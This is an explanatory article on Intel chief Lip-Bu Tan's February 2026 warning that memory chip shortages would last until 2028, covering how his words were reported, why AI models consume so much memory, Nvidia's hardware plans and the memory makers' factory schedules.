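# Lip-Bu Tan's February 2026 warning that the memory chip shortage would last until 2028

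## What did Lip-Bu Tan say about memory in February 2026?

On 3 February 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, said that buyers of memory chips could expect "no relief until 2028". Memory chips hold the data that computers, phones and servers are using or storing. By early 2026 they were scarce and their prices were rising fast. Tan got the date from companies that make the chips, and he attributed the shortage to the growth of artificial intelligence (AI). He was speaking in San Francisco at the AI Summit, a yearly event held by the network-equipment company Cisco, in an on-stage interview with Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer.

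Tan had run Intel since March 2025. Cisco's *Silicon & AI*, the web page for the session, also lists his twelve years running Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, and a long career in venture capital. Intel makes processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, and is the largest supplier of them for personal computers. It began as a memory company in 1968 but left the main branch of that business in the 1980s, so its customers must buy memory elsewhere. PC makers that cannot get memory have little use for more processors, so Tan was well placed to follow the shortage and also had a stake in it.

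### The wording

Patel had asked what would limit the growth of AI first, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Conference*, a machine-written summary of the session. CRN Asia's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) has the fullest journalist-edited extract of Tan's answer. In it, Tan says that memory is the biggest challenge for many of Intel's customers and that "there's no relief as far as I know". Tan cites conversations with "three key players, two of them I talk to very frequently", who "told me there's no relief until 2028", and adds a reason, "because I think AI sucks up a lot of memory". A little later, Tan warns that if anything is going to slow down, memory will be the cause.

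Most people saw a shorter version of the remark. It appeared in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028* (Bass, 2026), published by the news agency Bloomberg, and other outlets repeated it for days. This version has the same two phrases about relief, but it mentions Tan speaking to only two of the key players in memory, not three.

The two versions can be reconciled up to a point. Fintool's *Intel CEO Says Customers 'Knocking on the Door' for 18A Chips* (2026) is also machine-written, but its quotation keeps the hesitations of live speech and is probably close to what the audience heard. In it, Tan describes talking to "only three key players", two of them often, and then says, "they told me that Lip-Bu, there's no relief until 2028". "They" could mean all three companies or just the two he talks to often. Bass chose two, the safer count. Tan did not name the companies in any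 of these extracts, and RobotDyn's *Intel's Sobering Forecast Casts Shadow Over Memory Market* also notes that nobody disclosed their names. The world has only three large memory makers, though, so two of them make up most of the industry.

Some phrases attributed to Tan were written by reporters. Bass opened by writing that the shortage was likely to last at least two years, which is a fair inference from "until 2028" but not a quotation. The Asia Business Daily's *Intel CEO Warns of Memory Shortage Until 2028 Amid Soaring Prices* puts nearly the same sentence in quotation marks, as if Tan had said it. Tan did use the verb "suck up", but he was talking about AI in general. CRN Asia quotes him as saying "AI sucks up a lot of memory", and Bass quotes him as saying AI is going to "suck up a lot of memory". Constellation Insights' *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption* (2026) lists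 among its takeaways that GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work, are sucking up too much memory. That is the writer's paraphrase, and it shifts the blame to one kind of chip.

The evidence for Tan's remark about Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI processors, is weaker. Bass reports, without quoting him directly, that Tan said Nvidia would drive up demand further with its Rubin platform and the generation of products after it. The remark is missing from the CRN Asia extract, but it may well have been in the words the editors cut straight after "a lot of memory". Rubin was a natural example. NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a keynote that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave six weeks later describes Vera Rubin as the company's next system platform, after the Blackwell chips then in production.

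A few reports add a second product name, Feynman. According to the summary at the top of GMT Eight's *Intel CEO Chen Liwu Says Memory Makers Told Him Supply Tightness Won't* (2026) (Chen Liwu is Tan's name in Mandarin), both Rubin and Feynman are increasing memory use. In the article itself, Tan mentions only Rubin and "next-generation products". Feynman appears later, in a passage about reported plans for Intel to package those chips for Nvidia, and the name in the summary probably came from there. On this evidence, Tan named Rubin but not its successor.

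### The day and the venue

Cisco (2026) had announced the event in January as its "second annual AI Summit", starting at 9 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 3 February in San Francisco and online, and listed Tan among the speakers. Some reports give the wrong day. SemiMedia's *Intel warns memory shortages may last until 2028* (2026) puts Tan's speech on Monday, and Fintool's *Jensen Huang at Cisco AI Summit* (2026), dated 3 February, also puts Huang's appearance at the event on Monday.

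Tan made the remark once, at Cisco's AI Summit. Other retellings mention an "Intel annual summit", either in place of Cisco's or as a second occasion, but there is no sign of one. The confusion probably comes from a Seeking Alpha headline, *Intel Corporation (INTC) Presents at Second Annual AI Summit Transcript*, which omits the host's name. The transcript begins with Patel welcoming Tan, so it records the Cisco interview. Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Cisco AI Summit 2026 summary* (2026) places the same conversation at Cisco's summit on 3 February. Its list of Intel's other events that spring, from an investor conference to the shareholders' meeting, includes no Intel summit.

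### Memory chips, their makers and their prices

DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory, is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting the data, which disappears when the power goes off.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked as many as sixteen high. The stack sits right beside an accelerator (a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU), so data moves between the two much faster. Conventional DRAM here means all other DRAM, including the DDR5 modules in PCs and servers and the low-power LPDDR chips in phones. NAND flash, used in solid-state drives and phone storage, is a different technology that is slower than DRAM but keeps its data without power.

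Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States dominate the memory chip market. All three make DRAM, HBM and NAND flash. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese company, is a distant fourth in DRAM. All four make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are later cut up, and the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month. A wafer used for HBM can't be used for conventional DRAM, so demand for HBM from AI data centers can leave a maker of cheap laptops short of chips.

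Large buyers mostly pay a contract price, which they agree with a memory maker, usually for one quarter at a time. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery. It changes daily and covers a small part of the trade, while contract prices determine what most PCs, phones and servers cost to build. Market reports usually give the change from one quarter to the next, and these changes compound, so two successive rises of 50% leave a price at 2.25 times its starting level.

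The numbers were much larger than that in the week of Tan's interview. The Asia Business Daily reported that server DRAM was in short supply and that forecasters had just revised their estimates, with average DRAM prices now expected to rise by as much as 95% in the first quarter of 2026 from the quarter before. Bass described AI construction drawing supply away from ordinary computers and smartphones and raising prices, which could deter their buyers. Micron was winding up Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Intel had just agreed to develop a rival to HBM with Saimemory, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to SemiMedia, Saimemory planned a prototype by the end of March 2028 and sales in fiscal 2029, much too late to ease the shortage before the date Tan gave.

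Accounts differ on which of these products Tan meant. Cisco wrote in its own summary of the day that Tan called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the biggest bottleneck, while RobotDyn reported that he predicted a shortage of both DRAM and NAND flash. The quotations support neither account, since Tan says only "memory" in all of them. But he was describing a problem of Intel's customers, and Intel mainly sells processors for PCs and servers, which use conventional DRAM. Those customers were presumably complaining about DDR5 modules at least as much as about HBM, so DRAM of every kind fits the remark best. Whether Tan also meant NAND flash is a guess.

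### Four claims

The few sentences that Tan spoke contain four separate claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

1. AI is the cause of the shortage.
2. There will be no relief before 2028.
3. Nvidia's next products will add to the demand for memory.
4. If anything slows AI down, it will be memory.

In the CRN Asia extract, Tan attributes the 2028 date to the memory makers but introduces the reason, AI, with the words "because I think", so the explanation is his own, or at least he did not present it as theirs. AI can cause a shortage by buying memory or by drawing factories away from conventional DRAM, and his explanation could refer to either. There is also another possible cause. Memory makers cut production when prices collapsed in the slump of 2022 and 2023, so they had been limiting supply before orders from AI companies surged. Someone can accept this and still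 say that AI caused the shortage, in the sense that it would not have happened without AI. In this remark, Tan does not make the bigger claim that AI explains the shortage's whole size and length.

Tan's 2028 date came second-hand from memory makers. They are in the best position to know when the shortage will end, since they can see their own orders and know when their next factories will open. But they also sell memory, and gain when customers believe it will stay scarce. Tan qualified the date with "as far as I know" and offered no calculation.

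Bass's paraphrase of Tan's claim about Nvidia gives the direction of memory demand but not the size of the change, which would matter for the date the shortage ends. Nvidia's total demand is the number of accelerators it sells multiplied by the memory in each, and a new generation can raise both. If sales grow by 50% and each accelerator carries 50% more memory, demand grows by 125%, since 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. The claim would be wrong only if one of the two fell far enough to cancel the growth of the other, so it is the easiest of the four to get right.

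Tan said that if AI slowed down, memory would be the cause. He was ranking the obstacles and did not say that AI would slow down. Reports often left out the condition. Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) CEO says couple customers knocking on his door now*, a headline for traders, kept it, but CRN Asia's own introduction to the extracts said memory shortages "could bottleneck AI advancement until at least 2028", which is closer to a prediction.

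After memory, Tan named computing power as a constraint. He said customers were "crying for more products" and Intel had not prepared enough production to supply them. According to MarketBeat, he also listed the connections between chips, the software that manages large clusters of machines, and heat, which forces fast processors to slow down. Other guests at the summit emphasized different constraints. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named energy, infrastructure, security and slow adoption by businesses as the biggest limits on the impact of AI, according to Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap*. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, named power, cooling, land and the supply chain, according to theCUBE Research's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026). Neither summary has Altman or Garman singling out memory, but it could come under "infrastructure" or "supply chain", so their answers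 do not flatly contradict Tan's.

Testing the ranking therefore requires cases in which a company had the power, the building and the processors but still had to wait for memory. High memory prices alone would not be enough, because AI companies might pay them.

### What "relief" and "until 2028" can mean

Nobody at the summit defined "relief", and reports interpreted Tan's "no relief" loosely. Converge Digest wrote that customers would see "little relief for several years". TheCUBE Research used "no relief" in one paragraph and "limited relief" in its closing list. SMM's *Intel CEO Says Memory Shortage Issue May Not Be Resolved Until 2028* (2026), a translation from Chinese, rendered the phrase as "there are no mitigation measures in place at the moment", which is about remedies and is hardly a forecast.

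A memory buyer might use "relief" to mean at least three things: prices rise more slowly, prices fall, or supply meets demand. Suppose, as an invented example, that a memory module cost $100 at the end of 2025 and its price rose by 95% in the first quarter of 2026, to $195. If the price rises by another 20% in the next quarter, to $234, the increase has slowed sharply, but the buyer is paying more than ever. If it then falls by 10%, to about $211, the module still costs more than twice what it did at the start. Supply meets demand when everyone willing to pay the going price gets the chips they order, which can happen while the price is high.

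The makers cannot have meant slower price rises when they spoke of relief. There are eight quarters from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, and a 95% rise in each would multiply a price by about 209. Everyone in the industry must have known that the rises would slow long before 2028, so if a slowdown counted as relief, the forecast would already have been absurd when Tan repeated it.

"Relief" more likely means that supply meets demand, and some analysts have used the word that way. In its overview of the NAND flash market, Counterpoint Research's *Decoding the Memory Landscape* has an entry headed "2028 Relief" for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It explains that new output will not bring supply into balance until that year because factories take time to build. A memory maker would naturally think of relief this way too, because it knows when its factories will open but has to guess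 at prices.

Balance between supply and demand is also an uncertain measure of relief, because demand for memory depends on price. Altman made the same point about AI that day, saying that one can only say how much demand there will be "at different price levels". If memory prices climb high enough, some phone and PC makers will cut their orders or leave the market, and the remaining demand may then match supply without any new factories. The shortage would be over statistically, but a company that had given up its cheapest laptop would not call that relief. Tan was speaking for Intel's customers, and for them relief would have to include lower prices, or at least enough chips at a price their own products can bear. Buyers may also get relief at different times, since an AI company with a supply contract over several years can be comfortable while a small electronics firm is still searching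 for parts.

Read strictly, "until 2028" covers the time up to 31 December 2027 and leaves open what happens after that. Many people took it to mean that the shortage would end in 2028, which could be any time from January to December. Bass's "at least two years", counted from the day of the interview, runs to February 2028 or later.

Both readings would be wrong if memory became plentiful and cheaper during 2027. If the shortage dragged on into 2029, only the strict reading would be right. The wording supports the strict reading, because in every version of the quotation the makers rule out relief before 2028 but don't promise it for 2028 itself.

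## Why does AI need so much memory?

Tan explained the shortage by saying that "AI sucks up a lot of memory". The AI data centers that companies were building in 2026 mainly run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Running a model takes memory mainly for the model itself and for a record of every conversation in progress. A copy of the model takes up the same space whether it serves one person or a hundred, but the records grow with each user and each word.

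### The model's weights

A language model consists of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A weight often takes two bytes to store. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) uses Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, as its main example. That model has 70 billion weights, so at two bytes each it takes up 140 GB. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 GB of HBM, so the model needs at least two of them.

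Models have grown since then, and many newer ones need less calculation for their size but no less memory. In a design called mixture of experts, the model uses only a few of its parts to process each token (a word or a piece of one), but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different parts. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Even at half a byte per weight, it would fill 800 GB, the memory of ten H100s. Training needs even more memory per weight because the accelerators also have to store the corrections they are calculating.

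### The key-value cache

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. The text passes through many layers of calculation. In every layer the model calculates two sets of numbers for each token: a key, which later tokens use to find out how relevant this one is to them, and a value, which contains the information they then take from it. The keys and values of old tokens don't change, so the computer stores them to avoid calculating them again at every step. This store is the key-value cache, and its size follows from a short formula:

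cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Key-value heads are units that work in parallel within a layer, each with its own keys and values. The head dimension is how many numbers make up one key or one value.

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A token of English text is about four characters, or four bytes, so its cache entry is roughly 80,000 times bigger than the text. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs about 33 GB. At a million tokens the cache reaches 328 GB, more than twice the size of the model.

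Every user needs a separate cache, and the caches have to fit into whatever HBM the weights leave free. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, running on one H100. The weights take about 64 GB of the H100's 80 GB, which leaves 16 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB, so the H100 can serve eight users at a time. At that rate, a single conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 25 GB and would not fit.

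### Why the memory has to be fast

AI needs fast memory as well as a lot of it, so data centers can't just fill up with cheap DDR5 modules. To produce each token, the accelerator has to read every weight that the token uses and the conversation's whole cache. Singh calculates that a model with two-byte weights and a single user needs about one arithmetic operation for each byte it reads. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its HBM. The processor is therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the speed of the memory determines how fast the answer appears.

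An accelerator reads ordinary DRAM far more slowly than HBM because the data has to cross a narrow connection from another part of the server. In *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), that connection has about 2% of HBM's bandwidth. Moving a 50 GB cache takes 15 milliseconds from HBM and 800 milliseconds from the server's DRAM. If every token required the transfer from DRAM, the model would write barely more than one token a second.

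Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user. This doesn't work for the caches, because each conversation has its own. As conversations get longer, the caches therefore come to take up most of the space in HBM and most of the time spent reading it.

### Long conversations and agents

Conversations have become much longer. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which Singh says is taking requests from about a thousand tokens toward 100,000 or even a million. Agents, which carry out tasks by running code, searching and reading files, add the results of each step to the same conversation. NVIDIA says on its current product page for the Vera Rubin rack that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. The company sells the hardware that processes these tokens,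 so its figure is best taken as an upper limit.

Agents also pause while they wait for a program to finish or a person to reply. During a pause, the operator can delete the agent's cache and recalculate it later, or move it from HBM to DRAM or a solid-state drive. *LoomKV* (2026) measured the effect of having too little space outside HBM, using 64 agent sessions that shared 400 GB of DRAM plus solid-state drives. Cutting the combined capacity by 13%, from 1,200 GB to 1,040 GB, reduced useful output from 9.4 requests a minute to 4.6, because the system began discarding caches before the agents resumed and then had to rebuild them.

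The loss was so steep because the caches had only just fitted in memory, and adding memory beyond that point brought smaller gains. Extra DRAM and flash didn't help when the accelerator's own memory, its HBM, was full, because new requests had to wait for space there. An operator with many agents therefore needs enough of all three kinds of memory.

### HBM in Nvidia's accelerators

According to Bass's report, Tan expected Nvidia's Rubin platform and its successors to push memory demand up further. The increase in HBM per accelerator depends on which predecessor Rubin is compared with.

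Nvidia sells its largest systems as racks, cabinets in which many GPUs work as one machine. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, 50% more than the Blackwell rack (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*). That implies about 13.8 TB for the Blackwell rack, or 192 GB for each of its 72 GPUs. But Nvidia had already made this increase with Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Blackwell, which has 288 GB per GPU. The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) reported in March 2025 that Rubin would have the same amount.

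Nvidia's current specifications list 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM in production, for each Rubin GPU, and 20.7 TB for a rack of 72. A Rubin rack contains no more HBM than a Blackwell Ultra rack, although it can read its memory much faster. Rubin therefore raises demand for HBM above Blackwell Ultra's only if Nvidia sells more GPUs.

Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, was supposed to be a much bigger step. At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia presented a GPU with one terabyte of memory in 16 stacks of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. The GPU has four processor dies instead of Rubin's two, so part of the increase comes from putting more silicon in one package. Tom's Hardware, a computer news site, reported that the new rack would have 144 of these packages. Together they would contain 144 TB of HBM, about seven times as much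 as a Rubin rack.

By August that plan was in doubt. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia had begun to consider stacks of eight chips instead of twelve, and the older HBM4 instead of HBM4E. According to TrendForce, memory makers would not have enough wafer capacity for HBM in 2027, and the twelve-high HBM4E stacks might not be ready on time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* put the smallest design at 192 GB, a third less than Rubin has. Going from twelve chips to eight removes only a third of each stack's memory, so a design that small must also have fewer stacks or lower-capacity chips. In September, Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026) reported that Nvidia was moving toward the eight-high version.

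Feynman, the generation after that, is due in 2028. TrendForce reported in its coverage of the March conference that Feynman would use custom HBM, but did not say how much.

| Nvidia generation | HBM per GPU | GPUs per rack | HBM per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | about 192 GB | 72 | about 13.8 TB |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin Ultra, as presented in March 2026 | 1 TB | 144 | 144 TB |
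| Rubin Ultra, smallest design in tests | 192 GB | 144, if unchanged | 27.6 TB |
| Feynman | no figure yet | no figure yet | no figure yet |

A smaller Rubin Ultra would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's HBM purchases. TrendForce points out that, within one generation, using fewer chips in each stack lets the same supply of HBM serve more GPUs. The firm expected HBM shipments, measured by capacity, to grow 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Several cloud companies were also considering using less HBM in the AI chips they design themselves.

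### The other kinds of memory

Rubin raised the demand for phone memory more than the demand for HBM. Each pair of Rubin GPUs shares a Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also designs. The CPU has its own LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The rack has up to 54 TB of LPDDR, more than twice its HBM. CRN Asia puts this at 2.5 times the amount in a Blackwell rack, and *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) puts it at three times the amount in a Blackwell Ultra rack. According to Nvidia's page, a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would have 12 petabytes of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR. That much LPDDR would be enough for 2.5 million phones with 12 GB each.

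Nvidia could not get as much LPDDR as it wanted. In June 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported that memory makers' early plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of Nvidia's estimated needs. Nvidia halved the LPDDR on each Vera Rubin module so it could build more modules. TrendForce stressed that the cut did not reflect lower demand. In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) noted that Nvidia had changed the Vera CPU's published memory specification from 1.5 TB to "up to" 1.5 TB.

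Nvidia also sells Vera CPUs without GPUs, because agents give ordinary processors more to do. An agent that writes a program also has to run it and check the result, which happens on a CPU. One rack can hold as many as 256 Vera CPUs, according to Techtime's *Intel Lays the Groundwork for a Dedicated Robotics Business*. At 1.5 TB each, they would need 384 TB of LPDDR, or half that with the smaller modules. TrendForce expects AI servers to overtake smartphones as the largest market for this type of memory between 2028 and 2030.

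Many AI servers use DDR5. Techtime reports that Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin server has Intel Xeon processors, which take DDR5 modules like those in other servers. An AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one, according to *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026). TrendForce reports that cloud companies and server makers were already fitting smaller DDR5 modules in the first half of 2026 because of the shortage.

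Even the HBM that AI companies buy leaves less DDR5 and LPDDR for everyone else. HBM needs more wafer area per gigabyte, so each gigabyte of it displaces more than a gigabyte of the other types.

NAND flash is made on different production lines, so HBM does not directly take wafers from it. AI affects flash mainly by adding demand for storage of training data, saved copies of models and, increasingly, caches. *LoomKV* used solid-state drives for caches, and Nvidia's Rubin range includes a dedicated storage rack. There is less evidence of AI's effect on flash than on DRAM. NewMaxx (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Production Ramp-Up Is Now Squeezing TLC NAND Supply*, linked to a report that attributed a squeeze on one common type of flash in August to Rubin, but the report's title also mentions a slump in June, so the pressure was not constant.

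### Who buys the memory

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited by Roytburg, estimate that servers accounted for 60–70% of memory demand by the spring of 2026, up from about 30% before the AI boom. That share could rise because servers use more memory or because everyone else uses less, and Tan's claim would be affected differently in each case.

Suppose total demand before the boom was 100 units, with 30 for servers and 70 for everything else. If the other 70 stayed the same, servers would now have to use 130 units to reach a 65% share, so their demand would have more than quadrupled and total demand would have doubled. If the total had instead stayed at 100, servers would have gone from 30 to 65 and all other buyers from 70 to 35. Servers account for all of the growth in both cases. The actual change was probably between the two, since phone and PC makers have lost some of their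 supply to servers.

The estimate covers all servers, including those that run websites and company databases, so AI's share must be smaller. AI also causes part of the growth in ordinary servers, because AI agents run their programs on them. Without AI, only a large boom in ordinary computing could explain a doubling of the servers' share, and neither Roytburg nor TrendForce describes one. TrendForce attributes the widening gap in LPDDR to the spread of AI.

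Tan's claim that AI uses a great deal of memory is therefore well supported, and so is the weaker causal claim that the shortage would not have been this large without AI. It is harder to tell how much of the shortage's length is due to AI, because that also depends on how much capacity memory makers had built.

### Can software reduce the demand?

AI may not always need this much memory, because engineers are getting better at using less. Shrinking any factor in the cache formula shrinks the whole cache, and model designers began with the number of key-value heads. The older Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 MB of cache per token, about two and a half times as much as Llama-3-70B, although it is less than a fifth of the size. Each of its 40 attention heads has its own keys and values, whereas in Llama-3-70B groups of eight heads share one set.

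Singh sorts the techniques for managing the cache into five families:

- **Quantization** stores each number in fewer bits, for example 4 or 2 instead of 16.
- **Eviction** discards the tokens that later ones seem least likely to need. One method, SnapKV, keeps about a quarter of them and performs nearly as well on average, but eviction can fail abruptly when the answer depends on a discarded passage.
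- **Paging** allocates memory in small blocks as a conversation grows. Older systems reserved a large stretch in advance and wasted 60–80% of the cache memory, while paging wastes less than 4%.
- **Prefix caching** keeps one copy of text that many requests share, such as an operator's standard instructions.
- **Tiering** moves caches from HBM to DRAM or flash.

Not all of these techniques could ease the shortage. Tiering stores the same number of bytes, so it reduces demand for HBM by increasing demand for other types of memory. Paging is already standard, so AI companies were short of memory even after it had eliminated most of the waste.

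The largest measured savings come from redesigning the model. With a million tokens of context, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs only 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that the company had cut the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, which is 1/4 of the previous Flash model's figure and 1/437 of the first DeepSeek model's. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take up 89 MB, compared with 33 GB for Llama-3-70B. The part the operator keeps on flash or in the server's DRAM between requests fell to an eighth. DeepSeek also found the new model performed better than the previous one.

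But the number of weights also grew. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion in its main network and another 196 billion in a separate lookup memory, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion in its main network. At half a byte each, the 268 billion extra weights in the main network alone need 134 GB. The smaller cache saves about 2.7 GB for each conversation of a million tokens, so one copy of the model would have to serve about 50 such conversations at once to offset those extra weights. A busy service could exceed that number, but one with mostly short conversations might not.

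Not all other developers have caught up with DeepSeek. *FlashOffloading* (2026) examines GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that already compresses its keys and values, and finds that the model's cache still easily fills an accelerator's memory. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the cache takes about 95,000 bytes per token, so a million tokens would need about 95 GB, roughly a third of the HBM on a Rubin GPU.

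Investors have taken the possibility of lower demand seriously. On 24 March 2026, Google published TurboQuant, a method for compressing the cache, and shares in memory companies fell within hours. Micron lost 3% and the flash maker SanDisk 5.7%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Quartz reported that Samsung fell nearly 5% and SK Hynix 6%, and that analysts thought the long-term demand for chips had not changed. Wccftech's *Here Is The Unvarnished Truth About Google’s TurboQuant* pointed out that the method does not shrink the weights, and that operators could use the space it frees for longer conversations or more users. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption.

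The paradox applies here only if usage grows faster than the memory needed per token shrinks. Total cache memory is the number of tokens stored multiplied by the bytes per token, so if the bytes per token fall to a quarter, demand still rises if the number of tokens more than quadruples. Smaller caches encourage that growth, and DeepSeek presents its memory reductions as a way to make million-token conversations routine. A reduction of several hundred times would be much harder to offset, but DeepSeek took several generations of models to achieve it, and usage grew in the meantime.

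So far there is no sign that these techniques have lowered total demand. In June and August 2026, after TurboQuant came out, TrendForce reported unmet demand for LPDDR and HBM, and both reports looked ahead to 2027. They don't show what demand would have been without the savings, which may well have kept the shortage from getting worse. But in a shortage this severe, efficiency has to cut demand substantially before it reduces sales. If suppliers can cover only 60% of Nvidia's LPDDR needs, those needs would have to fall by 40% before the company had any reason to buy less than it is offered.

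## Why can't memory makers add enough capacity before 2028?

By 2026, memory makers had a strong incentive to produce more chips. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, reached 87% in its summer quarter, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). But the industry's output barely responded. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow about 20% in 2026, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). By June 2026, prices had soared and Micron had increased its planned investment for the fiscal year from $20 billion to $27 billion, yet it raised its forecast for shipment growth only to the low or mid 20s in percentage terms.

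Micron says the industry can't add capacity faster because it is short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. With enough money, memory makers can fill an existing cleanroom with machines fairly quickly, but building a new one takes years.

### From the first shovel to the first chips

To build a new memory plant, a company needs a site, permits, and a large supply of electricity and water. Builders put up the frame and fit out the cleanroom, and technicians then install the machines. Engineers start the first wafers, which take months to pass through hundreds of steps. The plant is still far from full output when those wafers are finished. Large customers test the chips before they order many of them, a stage known as qualification. In the last stage, the ramp, the maker adds more machines and raises the share of chips that work.

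Estimates of how long it takes to add capacity depend on what they include. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, estimates that building and equipping a plant takes at least two years. Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of the research firm TechInsights, estimates that expanding capacity takes more than three years, according to *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"* (박, 2026), a report on a seminar at South Korea's parliament.

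Micron's first Idaho plant fits the longer estimate. It was already under construction near Boise in mid-2024, well before the shortage, and Micron then planned to start operations there between September 2026 and September 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *Micron Confirms US Fab Expansion Plan*. In a television interview with Jim Cramer on 30 June 2026, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that new cleanrooms take a long time "from shovel in the ground to first wafers out". He said the plant would produce its first wafers by mid-2027 and increase output mainly in 2028, and that a second Idaho plant would start by the end of 2028 (Miami Herald's *Micron CEO Sanjay Mehrotra tells Jim Cramer memory chip shortage will persist*).

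Micron brought its Idaho schedule forward because of the shortage, but not by much. In September 2025 it expected the first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027. By December it had moved the date to the middle of that year, where it remains. The schedule for the second Idaho plant moved more because the plant was still being designed. Micron first expected it to add capacity "beyond 2028", then changed this to the end of 2028.

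New plants can also open later than planned. In mid-2024 Micron expected its first New York plant to start in 2028 or later, once it had regulatory approval. The company broke ground there in January 2026 and now expects supply in 2030 and beyond. On the June call, Mehrotra said such projects are held up around the world by long construction times, too few skilled tradespeople, complicated permits and the need for more energy infrastructure. High memory prices don't quickly fix any of these problems.

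SK Hynix's new site at Yongin, south of Seoul, shows how long the later stages take. The company is stacking three production floors and wants the first cleanroom ready by February 2027, according to Han (2026), in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*. It must then install and adjust the tools. The first production wafers are due in the fourth quarter of 2027, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*, a November report in a Korean electronics newspaper.

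### The schedule of new plants

The table lists the main projects in order of date for each company.

| Company | Project | What it adds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Singapore packaging plant | Capacity to stack and package HBM | From the first half of 2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | An existing plant of 300,000 square feet, bought by Micron | Sizeable shipments from mid-2027 |
| Micron | Idaho 1 | New DRAM plant | First wafers mid-2027, ramp mainly in 2028 |
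| Micron | Idaho 2 | New DRAM plant | First wafers late 2028 |
| Micron | New York 1 | New DRAM plant | 2030 or later |
| SK Hynix | Yongin 1, phase 1 | First section of a new plant | Cleanroom February 2027, first wafers fourth quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin 1, phase 2 | Second section of the same plant | Building complete June 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin 2 and Cheongju M17 | Two more plants | Approved August 2026, spending through 2031 |
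| Samsung | HBM expansion | $34 billion of investment | No firm date |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Southwestern South Korea | Four memory plants | Up to five years to prepare the sites |
| CXMT | Expansion in China | Mostly conventional DRAM | Under way, no firm date |

Micron has said when its plants will start, but not how many wafers per month each will add, so total supply can't be calculated from the schedule.

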